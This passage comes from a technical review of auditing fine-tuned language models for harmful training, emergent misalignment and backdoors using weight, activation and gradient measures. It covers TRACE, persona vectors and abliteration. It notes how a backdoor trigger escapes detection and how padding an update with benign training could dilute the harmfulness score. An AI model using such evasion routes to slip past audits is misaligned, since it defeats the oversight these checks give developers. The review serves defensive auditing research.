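where the double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 1 if one set of directions contains the other and 0 if the sets are orthogonal. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should overlap most, because one builds refusals and the other destroys them. That pair never overlapped most, in any layer of any model. In the main comparisons the strongest overlap was between the harmful and the useful updates.

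Ponkshe and colleagues also kept only the part of a fine-tune's update that lay along the main directions of the alignment update. In Llama 2 7B, keeping a quarter of these directions gave a harmfulness score of 2.34 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.91 for a quarter of the directions from a random matrix. For the maths fine-tune, accuracy was 24% with the alignment directions and 23% with the random ones. They conclude that the alignment directions make any update more effective. The effect in this example looks larger for harmfulness than for maths, but the general pattern across models supports their conclusion. Removing these directions from a fine-tune with mixed data reduced both harmfulness and maths ability.

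This is a strong objection to any proxy that measures how much of an update lies in a "safety subspace", but a weaker one to a proxy that uses signed inner products. For example, the updates uvᵀ and −uvᵀ have the same output direction, so their overlap is 1, but their cosine is −1 and they have opposite effects on the layer. Two fine-tunes can therefore share a subspace and still be easy to distinguish. Part of the overlap may also reflect the training procedure, since the harmful and useful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same recipe, whereas the alignment update came from the developer's much longer process.

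The results rule out using a harmful reference alone. If maths and harmful training overlap this much, a maths fine-tune may look suspicious merely because it is a fine-tune.

### TRACE, step by step

In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare an unknown update with harmful and non-harmful reference fine-tunes at once. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Their method, TRACE, needs only weights once the reference fine-tunes exist.

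The first step is to take the inner product of two updates, matrix by matrix, and add up the results. TRACE uses the query and value matrices of the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that let each token draw information from other tokens. With LoRA, nobody has to compute the full matrices. The inner product of B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (B₁A₁)ᵀB₂A₂, and moving a factor from one end of the product to the other leaves a trace unchanged, so

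⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = tr((B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ))

The auditor then multiplies by the two scaling constants, α₁/r₁ and α₂/r₂. Both brackets contain small matrices, 8 by 8 if both ranks are 8. For a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the calculation takes about 524,000 multiplications. Multiplying the full updates entry by entry would take 16.8 million, and the auditor would have to compute both updates first.

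The auditor next trains three kinds of reference on the base model. Bao and colleagues made up to sixteen of each, with 64 examples per fine-tune:

- Harmful compliance pairs harmful prompts with answers that comply.
- Refusal uses harmful prompts from the same sources but answers them with one of eight fixed refusals.
- Benign training uses ordinary conversations, maths problems and programming tasks.

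Averaging the updates of each kind gives a harmful prototype μ_C, a refusal prototype, and a benign prototype. Averaging the refusal and benign prototypes gives a non-harmful prototype μ_N to compare with μ_C.

TRACE then looks for the mixture of the two that comes closest to the unknown update x:

minimise ‖x − γ_C μ_C − γ_N μ_N‖², with γ_C ≥ 0 and γ_N ≥ 0

The score is the harmful share of the mixture:

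s_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

(A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

Suppose both prototypes have length 1 and their inner product is 0.5, so they overlap considerably. An unknown update has an inner product of 0.8 with μ_C and 0.7 with μ_N. Setting the derivatives to zero gives γ_C + 0.5γ_N = 0.8 and 0.5γ_C + γ_N = 0.7, whose solution is γ_C = 0.6 and γ_N = 0.4. The table shows two other updates.

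| Update | Product with μ_C | Product with μ_N | γ_C | γ_N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

All three updates have positive inner products with the harmful prototype, as expected from *Mostly Reading*. The fit corrects for the overlap between the prototypes and spreads the scores out. For update R, the unrestricted solution would make γ_C negative, so the fit sets it to zero.

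Dividing by the sum removes the effect of the update's size, as a cosine does, so update P would still score 0.6 if it were a hundred times smaller. In Bao and colleagues' comparison of designs, this division raised the rank correlation with the share of harmful training from 0.917 to 0.978. The score also doesn't depend on the part of x outside the plane of the two prototypes. An update with products of 0.008 and 0.007 also gets 0.6, even if it has length 1 and resembles neither prototype. Reporting the size of the part outside the plane next to the score would let the auditor spot such cases.

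### How well the score follows harmful training

For the main test, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B on mixtures of harmful and benign examples. They used 19 harmful shares from 0% to 100% and ran ten fine-tunes per share and model, for a total of 760. Each fine-tune used 100 examples and 100 training steps. The rank correlation between score and harmful share was 0.986 to 0.992. For larger models, it was 0.994 on Qwen3-14B and 0.960 on Qwen3-32B.

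A correlation across harmful-data shares from 0% to 100% is weak evidence of how well the method detects the low shares at which someone might hide harmful data. The AUROC for distinguishing fine-tunes with harmful data from wholly benign ones was 0.718 at a 1% share, 0.843 at 2% and 0.995 at 5%. Each dataset had 100 examples, so a 1% share is a single harmful answer, and the lower AUROC there is unsurprising.

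The matched control is the best part of the study. For each harmful fine-tune, Bao and colleagues made a second one that differed only in replacing the harmful answers with refusals. TRACE separated the two kinds with an average AUROC of 0.988, and the AUROC was still 0.843 at a 1% share. Harmful prompts alone therefore do not produce a high score.

A weakness of this control is that the refusals in the test and in the references come from the same eight templates, so TRACE may partly be detecting boilerplate. Varied, individually written refusals would be a harder test. After Bao and colleagues adjusted for the length of prompts and answers, the correlation between score and harmful share stayed between 0.953 and 0.976. The comparison with benign fine-tunes doesn't depend on the templates, but in that comparison the prompts differ as well as the answers.

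Bao and colleagues also conclude that the score depends more on the share of harmful examples than on their number. Quadrupling the dataset at a fixed share changed the score by less than 0.02 on average. However, every run had 100 steps of 16 examples, so at a 20% share the model processed about 320 harmful examples, counting repeats, whether the dataset contained 50 examples or 200. The experiment separates the effect of the share from that of the number of distinct harmful examples, but not from that of the amount of harmful training.

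The ordering was robust to other changes. When the learning rate, number of steps, LoRA rank or scaling constant changed, the curve of scores against harmful share still had a correlation of at least 0.993 with the original curve. The absolute scores shifted, though, so an auditor can't use the same threshold across these settings. References trained on one harmful dataset also worked for fine-tunes trained on another, with correlations of 0.791 to 0.970. Even one reference of each kind gave correlations of 0.919 to 0.959, and four to eight did nearly as well as sixteen.

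### The comparison with other methods

Bao and colleagues ran five other methods on the same fine-tunes. Update norm is the length of the update, and the spectral method uses statistics of its singular values. WeightWatch-SVD is their adaptation of Zhong and Raghunathan's method. PEFTGuard is a classifier trained on labelled adapters, and CANARY compares the activations of the base model and the fine-tune on 30 fixed prompts. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the four models.

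| Method | Benign controls, same data sources | Matched refusals | Different harmful dataset | Newly written data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.911 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Update norm | 0.709 | 0.744 | 0.643 | 0.704 |
| Spectral | 0.640 | 0.681 | 0.632 | 0.664 |
| WeightWatch-SVD | 0.586 | 0.566 | 0.613 | 0.661 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.435 | 0.152 | 0.333 | 0.353 |
| CANARY | 0.676 | 0.661 | 0.734 | 0.727 |

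TRACE wins by a wide margin, but the table is weaker evidence about its rivals than it looks. Zhong and Raghunathan designed their method for matrices that these adapters don't change, and they do not define a single score per model. The adapted version compares only the input directions of the updates and discards their signs. According to Nikolich and colleagues' results, LoRA's random starting matrix scrambles those directions, so the low scores are little evidence about how well the original method works. Bao and colleagues also had to reconstruct CANARY from its published description because no official code was available, and they changed PEFTGuard's network to fit their adapters.

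PEFTGuard's 0.152 is far below 0.5 because it usually scored the refusal fine-tune higher than the matching harmful one. It had therefore learned a real difference between adapters but associated it with the wrong label.

The length of the update alone did surprisingly well when most of the data was harmful. Against matched refusals, its AUROC was 1.000 at harmful shares of 75% and 100%, as good as TRACE's, but only 0.625 at 5%. TRACE's advantage was in fine-tunes with a small share of harmful data. An auditor who worries mainly about crude uncensoring may therefore gain little from building references, at least for fine-tunes that share a recipe.

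### Does the score predict attack success?

To test how the score relates to behaviour, Bao and colleagues trained fifteen fine-tunes of each of four models, five on harmful answers, five on refusals and five on benign data, and saved each fine-tune at five points during training. They attacked the resulting 300 checkpoints with four jailbreak methods and used an automatic classifier to judge the answers. The rank correlation between the score and the attack success rate was 0.931 for Llama, 0.887 for Qwen, 0.854 for OLMo and 0.716 for Mistral.

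The gap between harmful and harmless fine-tunes could produce much of this correlation by itself. Bao and colleagues therefore also report partial correlations, which measure the relationship that remains after adjusting for training objective and training stage.

| Model | Rank correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.931 | 0.52 |
| Qwen | 0.887 | 0.31 |
| OLMo | 0.854 | 0.30 |
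| Mistral | 0.716 | −0.18 |

The squared partial correlation is the share of the remaining variation that the score accounts for. It is 27% for Llama, about 10% for Qwen, 9% for OLMo and 3% for Mistral, where the correlation has the wrong sign. Most of the overall correlation therefore seems to come from differences between objectives and from training progress. An auditor can be fairly confident that a high-scoring fine-tune learned from harmful answers, but the highest-scoring one is not necessarily the most dangerous.

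Within single training runs, the score and attack success rose or fell together in 46 of 60 cases. That is more than would be expected by chance, but each run has only five data points, and both quantities may simply change with training time.

A larger experiment by Bao and colleagues is more encouraging, partly because it resembles ordinary practice. They trained Llama and Qwen on 10,000 varied instructions, 0% to 10% of them harmful, and reused the old references. The score's correlation with the harmful share was 0.979 for Llama and 0.992 for Qwen, and its correlation with attack success was about 0.89 and 0.92. In the matched comparison, including 100 harmful answers instead of 100 refusals among the 10,000 examples raised Llama's attack success by 38 percentage points and its score by 0.257. Qwen's increases were much smaller, at 11.5 points and 0.064. The harmful share still drives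 both the score and attack success, and three fine-tunes per share are too few to tell whether the score predicts anything that the share doesn't.

None of this covers the fine-tunes that Springer and colleagues studied, in which training on maths problems or ordinary instructions eroded refusals. The references represent harmful answers, refusals and benign data, so a maths fine-tune would probably be close to the benign references however much damage it did. TRACE measures what somebody trained the model to do, so detecting accidental damage needs a different test.

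### Where the references run out

Many fine-tunes reach the auditor as full fine-tunes instead of LoRA adapters. Bao and colleagues built references of both types and compared their directions from non-harmful to harmful. The cosine between the LoRA and full fine-tuning directions was 0.006 for Llama, 0.004 for Mistral and 0.003 for Qwen, but 0.951 for OLMo. They don't explain this discrepancy, and it deserves checking. LoRA references still ranked full fine-tunes by harmful share with correlations of 0.916 to 0.991, and full fine-tuning references ranked LoRA fine-tunes about as well.

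Because the score is a ratio, it can still order full fine-tunes correctly when their updates are nearly orthogonal to the LoRA prototypes. The projections onto the prototypes may be tiny, but the order holds if they change steadily with the harmful share and the noise is even smaller. The query and value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B have about 671 million entries, so the cosine similarity between random directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.00004, and 0.006 is about 150 times that. This probably explains why the method works, though the score depends on a very small part of the update.

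Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and learns from rewards, may be a bigger problem. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. Nikolich and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on maths with both methods from the same LoRA starting point. The update from GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, had a cosine of 0.025 with the supervised update and was about a tenth as long. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, gave a cosine of about 0.06, although its learning rate was also ten times lower. These figures don't show that TRACE would fail, because it could still order full fine-tunes that had even smaller cosines with LoRA references. Nobody seems to have tried TRACE on a model that learned harmful behaviour from rewards.

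TRACE failed to detect backdoored models with its original references. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers whenever the prompt contained "SolidGoldMagikarp". In a check with half the training data poisoned, the trigger worked at least 99.7% of the time, while the models were toxic on at most 0.5% of clean prompts. Across poisoning rates from 1% to 50%, TRACE's AUROC was 0.232, so it usually rated backdoored models as less harmful than clean ones. At rates of 25% and 50%, the AUROC was exactly zero, meaning TRACE rated every backdoored model as less harmful than every clean one.

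Adding a backdoor prototype, made from 24 reference fine-tunes per model, raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Results varied widely by model, from 0.990 for Qwen to 0.615 for Mistral and 0.563 for OLMo. With eight backdoor references instead of 24, the AUROC was only 0.35. The references also used the same trigger and poisoned dataset as the models under test, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor could not do. The extra prototype slightly reduced performance on benign controls from the same data sources, by 0.037, and on newly written data, by 0.046.

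Bao and colleagues did not test whether someone could deliberately evade the method, but judging from how the score is calculated, someone could probably do so easily. Suppose the maker of update P in the worked example adds a large benign update that raises γ_N from 0.4 to 3.4. The score falls from 0.6 to 0.15, although the harmful part is unchanged. The added update might weaken the harmful behaviour, but Ilharco and colleagues' experiments give little reason to expect this. When they added the task vectors of two image tasks to one model, it kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate fine-tunes.

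## Measuring an update against a steering direction

Finding a steering direction takes less work than training new reference fine-tunes for every base model, because the auditor only has to run the base model on contrasting prompts. The auditor can also check what the direction does by adding it to the activations and reading the model's answers. But a direction is useful for auditing only if fine-tuning that changes the behaviour also moves the model along that direction.

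### How to find a steering direction

The auditor collects inputs that bring out a behaviour (D⁺) and similar inputs that don't (D⁻), averages the model's activations over each set, and subtracts:

v = mean of h(x) over D⁺ − mean of h(x) over D⁻

Here h(x) is the activation vector after a chosen layer, taken from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The subtraction removes what the two sets share, such as the language and the chat format.

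*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) finds a refusal direction using activations on harmful and harmless requests, recorded at the end of the user's turn, just before the model answers. Character traits show up more in answers than in requests, so *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits in open-weight models, uses activations from the answers. It averages them over the tokens of answers the model writes when instructed to display the trait, then subtracts the average for answers written under the opposite instruction.

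Each layer gives a different v, so the auditor has to choose one. For their Llama models, Glass and colleagues include behavioural tests in the extraction. They discard a candidate if adding it fails to make the model refuse harmless requests, if it disturbs the answers to harmless requests too much, or if it comes from the last fifth of the layers. They then keep the remaining candidate whose removal reduces refusals most.

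A steering direction found in a base model probably keeps its meaning in most models fine-tuned from it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for four traits, taken from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, still steered the finished instruction-tuned model. Most fine-tunes change a model far less than all the training between those checkpoints and the finished model.

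### The shift along a persona vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) is the best-known study of fine-tuning and steering directions. A persona vector is a steering direction for a character trait. An automatic pipeline writes the contrasting prompts from a short description of the trait. The researchers studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

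They then fine-tuned the models on datasets that induce bad traits. One consisted of maths problems with mistaken answers, and training on it made the models more evil and sycophantic as well as more prone to hallucination. To measure such a change, one runs the base model and the fine-tune on the same prompts and computes

shift = v̂ · (mean h_fine-tuned − mean h_base)

where v̂ is v scaled to length one. The change in how strongly a model expressed a trait correlated strongly with this shift, both for traits that the data was meant to induce and for accidental ones.

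Unlike vᵀΔW, the shift reflects real inputs and the changes in earlier layers, so it may well work where a weights-only score fails. The correlation might be weaker among ordinary published fine-tunes, because Anthropic built its datasets to induce traits, and a wide range of outcomes makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

The second measure, projection difference, forecasts the shift before any fine-tuning. For each training prompt x with answer y, the base model also writes its own answer y₀. The projection difference is the average over the dataset of

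v̂ · (h(x, y) − h(x, y₀))

Subtracting the base model's answer matters because training a model on what it would have written anyway changes it little. If a prompt asks for a villain's speech, the dataset's answer may lie far along the evil direction, but so will the base model's, and the difference may be close to zero.

This measure predicted well which of the datasets would induce which traits. Anthropic also tried it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with language models. Models fine-tuned on the examples with the highest projection difference for a trait expressed that trait more than models fine-tuned on random examples, and those fine-tuned on the lowest typically expressed it less. The pattern held after another language model removed the examples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining examples looked harmless to human readers. For example, requests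 for romantic roleplay scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination. This is better evidence than the first test because nobody designed these conversations to induce a trait. However, the test compares groups of examples, so it doesn't show how precisely the score predicts the size of a change.

Both measures require running a model. Measuring the shift takes forward passes through the base model and the fine-tune. Projection difference requires the training data, which few publishers disclose, and the base model's answer to every training prompt. It is therefore more useful to a company that offers fine-tuning and can see its customers' data than to an auditor who has only the finished model.

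### The weights-only version

Without running the model, the auditor can only look at vᵀΔW, which leaves out the input x in vᵀΔW x. The usual statistic compares its length with the length for random directions. For a random direction r of length one in d dimensions, the squared length of rᵀΔW averages ‖ΔW‖²/d, so the typical ratio, or enrichment, is

enrichment = √d · ‖v̂ᵀΔW‖ / ‖ΔW‖

An update that writes no more along v than along an average direction scores about 1. The maximum is √d, about 72 for a model with 5,120 activation coordinates. Plain abliteration reaches this maximum because the whole edit writes along v.

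The comparison only makes sense for matrices that write to the residual stream, which are the attention output matrix and the last matrix of each MLP. An adapter that changes only the query and value matrices, the ones TRACE uses, therefore has no update that can be compared directly. The auditor can still compare a value matrix's update by first multiplying it by the attention output matrix. This doesn't work for a query matrix, which affects only which tokens attend to which.

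In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) measured enrichment in fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-32B. They trained on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and trained the matched control on the same requests answered with secure code. The direction v separates misaligned from aligned answers. To measure behaviour, they asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, sampled at least 800 answers, and had another model grade them. The LoRA fine-tunes in the table have rank 32.

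| Base model | Method | Enrichment, insecure code | Enrichment, secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | LoRA | 3.15 | 1.37 | 1.84% |
| Instruction-tuned | LoRA | 3.68 | 1.71 | 3.41% |
| Pretrained | Full fine-tuning | 1.32 | 1.28 | 0.06% |
| Instruction-tuned | Full fine-tuning | 1.43 | 1.45 | 0.34% |

Enrichment was highest in the fine-tunes that became misaligned. It was more than twice as high for insecure code as for secure code, so it reflects the training answers and not only the use of LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt describe the update as "strongly concentrated" on the persona direction, which is an overstatement. If enrichment is a ratio of lengths, a value of 3.68 means that only 3.68²/5,120, or 0.26%, of the update's squared size lies along v.

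They also took v from LoRA fine-tunes on insecure code, which may favour the insecure-code row of the table. An auditor who extracted a direction from the base model alone might find less enrichment.

### Rank and the reversed sign

Drake and Eberstadt also varied the LoRA rank. Here they measured the cosine between v and the average shift in activations, which required running the models. Unlike the length of vᵀΔW, this cosine has a sign.

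| Training on insecure code | Cosine of the shift with v | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |

More capacity made the model less misaligned. To explain this, Drake and Eberstadt propose that the instruction-tuned model can already represent a misaligned persona that is somewhat inclined to write insecure code. On their account, a rank-1 update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens the persona, whereas full fine-tuning can learn the skill separately. The share of insecure code in the models' answers to coding prompts did tend to rise with rank, though unevenly.

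The controls don't support reading the negative cosine as a sign that full fine-tuning made the model safer. Across four seeds, full fine-tuning gave an average cosine of −0.073 on insecure code and −0.065 on secure code, so the reversal comes from full fine-tuning in this setting, whether or not the code was secure. The cosine was still about −0.12 when Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest rank-1 component of the full update, so the reversal isn't caused by a larger benign component masking a misaligned one.

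Drake and Eberstadt replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice. After full fine-tuning, 22% of the model's answers were misaligned. The enrichment was 2.40 along the persona direction and 2.00 along an unrelated sentiment direction, and they call this check inconclusive. These figures are probably on the same scale as the enrichments above. If so, the weights-only score was lower for this model than for one with 3.4% misaligned answers. The activations distinguished the persona direction from the sentiment direction much more clearly.

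An auditor can't use the same enrichment threshold for LoRA and full fine-tunes, but it is often easy to find out which method was used. Even after a rank-r LoRA adapter is merged into the published weights, each matrix's update has at most r singular values clearly above rounding error. For a low-rank update, the auditor can compare the enrichment with that of harmless fine-tunes of the same rank. For a full fine-tune, low enrichment is almost no evidence of safety, because it is equally low for models trained on insecure and secure code and not much higher for the model trained on the medical advice that did the most damage.

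These results may not extend beyond Qwen2.5-32B. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models in the same family showed no peak in misalignment at low rank, and another group reported that full fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o. The comparison between ranks also uses only one training run per rank.

### When behaviour returns and the edit stays

Glass and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against inferring a model's behaviour from its weights along a steering direction. They edited a steering direction into the weights of five instruction-tuned models, then fine-tuned the edited models to test whether a change in behaviour appears as a change along that direction. An auditor would treat the edited model as the base model.

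The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. One edit used abliteration to remove refusal, completely in the Llama models and partly in the other two. The other made answers shorter by amplifying the weights' existing output along a brevity direction. Each edited model then went through two separate runs of full fine-tuning, one supervised on general instructions and one using reinforcement learning with a reward model, for a total of 20 runs.

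To measure how much of an edit the later training had undone, Glass and colleagues computed

ρ = (‖v̂ᵀW_ft‖ − ‖v̂ᵀW_edit‖) / (‖v̂ᵀW_orig‖ − ‖v̂ᵀW_edit‖)

where the subscripts stand for the fine-tuned, edited and original weights. At ρ = 0 the edit is intact, and at ρ = 1 the weights write as much along v as they did originally.

Abliteration reduced the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning then raised it to 61%, although only about 0.1% of the 262,144 training examples were refusals. But ρ averaged only 0.010 in these runs, so an auditor who checked the weights would have found the abliteration almost untouched.

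Over all 20 runs, the correlation between ρ and the recovery of the original behaviour was 0.23 (p = 0.32), which is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With 20 independent runs, 0.23 would be compatible with a true correlation between about −0.24 and 0.61, and these runs aren't independent, because each model appears four times. The runs also differed little in ρ. Complete abliteration removes everything that the edited matrices write along v, whereas the later training changed what they write along a random direction by about 0.55%, so it could hardly have restored much of the edit. Refusals recovered with ρ near 0.01, which is much stronger evidence than the correlation that the two are unrelated.

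The averages for the four conditions show more clearly how a weights-only score can mislead.

| Edit and later training | Steering effect lost | Update along v, relative to original weights | Same, compared with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed, supervised | 69% | 2.13% | 2.5 times |
| Refusal removed, reinforcement learning | 2% | 0.71% | 4.1 times |
| Answers shortened, supervised | 27% | 1.35% | 1.7 times |
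| Answers shortened, reinforcement learning | −3% | 0.65% | 3.5 times |

On average, the updates were 2.9 times as large along the steering direction v as along a random direction. But this ratio was higher after reinforcement learning, which hardly changed the behaviour, than after supervised fine-tuning, which changed it a lot, so ranking the four conditions by the ratio puts the two with large behaviour changes last. Ranking them by the raw size of the update along v gives the right order, but probably because supervised fine-tuning made larger updates in every direction. Four averages from two training recipes aren't enough to tell whether the size along v predicts behaviour change or just reflects the overall size of the update.

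In the six runs with complete abliteration, Glass and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between v̂ᵀW_orig, the pattern that abliteration had removed, and v̂ᵀU, the corresponding part of the update U from the later training. It averaged 0.071. They conclude that the models recovered refusal through other pathways, because the updates hardly restored the old pattern.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. The effect of v̂ᵀU depends on how well it matches the activations on harmful requests, and it can match them without resembling the old pattern. Suppose the old pattern had a cosine of 0.05 with those activations, and the new one has a cosine of 0.5 but only 2% of the old one's length. The push along v would then be 20% as large as the original. Part of the refusal signal could therefore have returned along the same direction through new input patterns. Glass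 and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether v still controls refusals after fine-tuning. They also measured only the matrices they edited, so changes in the query, key and value matrices may have helped restore refusals.

Either way, the result counts against weights-only proxies. The behaviour changed greatly, but an auditor couldn't have used either the share of the edit undone or the enrichment as a warning. Glass and colleagues expect the edit to be at least as stable under LoRA, but they didn't test this.

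### Training that reproduces a known direction

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the model does learn the expected direction. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. A "teacher" model with a system prompt about loving cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student", a copy of the same model without that prompt, trains on them. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this training raised the rate at which the student named the cat as its favourite animal from 2% to an average of 68% over six runs.

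Blank and colleagues extracted a teacher vector by subtracting the average activations under a neutral system prompt from those under the cat prompt. They measured the cosine between this vector and the shift that fine-tuning produced in the student. The cosine rose steadily during training, but stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher. Resetting the student's activations along its learned direction to the base model's values removed more than half of the learned preference.

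In a second set of experiments, they replaced the system prompt with a steering vector so that they knew what the teacher's activations contained. With rank-8 LoRA, the cosine between the student's shift and this vector exceeded 0.5 within the first 1,000 training steps, even for random vectors. Under full fine-tuning, it exceeded 0.3 for every trait they tried, but the student showed the traits more weakly. With the original system prompts and numbers, full fine-tuning transferred no preference in any of three models. Transfer with LoRA also required an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, such as Adam. Plain gradient descent failed even when it reached a similar training loss. This is unlikely to matter much to auditors, because most people fine-tune language models with Adam or something similar.

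This result is encouraging because an auditor inspecting the training data would have found only numbers, yet the change was clear in the activations. The auditor would still have to think of testing for cats. Blank and colleagues also measured only activations, so their results don't show that ΔW would have revealed the direction.

A large shift along a vector doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. The students also learned random vectors, which have no recognisable meaning. They learned vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang, but these traits barely showed in the teacher's ordinary answers and didn't transfer to the students. Across 16 animals, the students' preferences tracked how well each teacher vector could steer the untrained model (rank correlation 0.75 for Qwen). Steering had no effect for four animals, and the students didn't learn those preferences.

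### When to expect a match

The results for cats and refusals probably differ because of what the model had to learn from the training data. The teacher's system prompt acted much like a constant shift in activations, so the student could imitate the data by learning the same shift. A constant shift towards refusal, however, would also have made the model refuse ordinary requests, which made up nearly all of the training data, so training would have penalised it. To recover refusals, the model had to learn to refuse some inputs and answer others, which a single direction in the weights describes poorly.

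When Drake and Eberstadt rebuilt the bad medical advice update from its strongest singular directions, misalignment increased gradually as they added more of them, up to 256 per matrix, so the change was spread widely over the weights. Yet removing the persona direction from the fine-tuned model's activations reduced misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Measuring the activations captures the combined effect of many small changes in different layers, which can apparently push the activations along v even though no single ΔW is concentrated on it.

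The choice of direction matters even in activations. Drake and Eberstadt tried using the difference between the instruction-tuned and pretrained models instead of the persona direction. All their fine-tunes of the instruction-tuned model on code, secure or insecure, moved back towards the pretrained model, with cosines of about −0.75 to −0.80. These cosines are much larger in magnitude than those between the same models' shifts and the persona direction, but they don't distinguish misaligned models from harmless ones.

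The persona direction has the opposite weakness of being too specific. Directions from fine-tunes on insecure code and on medical, financial and sports advice had pairwise cosines of only 0.03 to 0.27, after correcting for activations varying much more in some directions than in others. Directions from different training runs on the same code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. A direction extracted from one kind of misalignment may therefore miss another, so an auditor looking for emergent misalignment would need several.

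Blank and colleagues' results make it sensible to test each direction by steering, but a direction that fails the test may still be useful. Drake and Eberstadt could read the persona from the pretrained Qwen model's activations with an AUROC of about 0.89. Steering that model along the direction mostly made it incoherent, yet LoRA training on insecure code still made it misaligned. For a pretrained base model, it is safer to run the steering test on an instruction-tuned relative.

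The weights-only score therefore works best when a low-rank update applies roughly the same push to most inputs and the steering direction has been shown to steer the behaviour in question. If such an update scores well above a matched control of the same rank, the auditor has good reason to test it. A low score doesn't justify skipping the test, especially for a full fine-tune.

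## Forecasting from gradients

Unlike a weights-only steering score, the gradient of the behaviour margin accounts for real prompts and for the effect of each matrix on all later layers. An auditor who has the weights of a finished fine-tune can multiply this gradient by the weight update to estimate, to first order, the change in the margin. Before anyone trains on a dataset, an auditor can forecast the effect of training by multiplying the gradient by the first training step.

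*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail Nadaf, tries both calculations on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

### The first step on insecure code

Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. At the first step that estimate is just the size of the current gradient, so only the sign is left and every weight moves up or down by the learning rate. Nadaf therefore averages the training loss L over 64 examples and computes

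u = −sign(∇L)

reading = ∇M · u

A positive reading means the first step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one. Suppose a model has three weights and a loss gradient of (0.3, −0.002, 5), so that u = (−1, 1, −1). If the margin gradient is (−2, 1, 0.5), the reading is 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5. The middle weight's margin gradient enters this sum at full size, although its loss gradient is 2,500 times smaller than the last weight's.

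The margins come from 195 pairs of answers to 75 prompts, nearly all unrelated to code. Three published models, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, wrote the answers, and another model graded one answer in each pair as misaligned and the other as aligned. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so differences in writing style between models don't affect the margin.

Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as material for a security course. In the original experiments on emergent misalignment, this educational framing largely removed the broad misalignment, so the pair makes a good matched control. The reading was higher for insecure code on 52 of the 75 prompts. The average excess was 1.3 million nats per unit step (a nat is a unit of natural log-probability), with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 1.9 million. The figure is this large only because a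 unit step would change each of about ten billion weights by 1. The excess is about 7% of the reading that both versions share, and the two versions' readings have a correlation of 0.99 across prompts.

So the intent behind the code affects the first fine-tuning step, but only slightly. Without the matching educational dataset for comparison, an auditor would miss the effect or, worse, misinterpret it. The table gives the average cosine between the margin gradient and the first step on several kinds of data.

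| Training data for the first step | Cosine with the margin gradient |
|---|---|
| The misaligned test answers themselves | 0.0721 |
| Insecure code, with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.0316 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Secure code | 0.0182 |
| Insecure code, framed as educational | 0.0178 |

Anyone who ranked these datasets by cosine would investigate the harmless chat before the insecure code. Nadaf doesn't know what the large shared component consists of. In a related experiment, the model's usual aligned answers also became more likely, which counts against the explanation that any training makes the model less likely to give them. A positive cosine alone is not evidence that data are harmful or harmless.

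Differences in the reading between versions of the same data seem more useful. In another test, Nadaf prefixed the training prompts with a framing that made the bad behaviour unsurprising. The reading was 1.5 million lower than with a scrambled framing of the same length. A company could use such a comparison to choose between two ways of presenting a dataset, although nobody trained the models to the end to check whether the lower reading led to better behaviour.

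### What the forecast predicts

Nadaf fine-tuned the model on both versions of the code, with three random seeds each, and measured the margins again at six points up to step 375, the end of training. The correlations below are between a prompt's first-step reading and how far its margin later moved.

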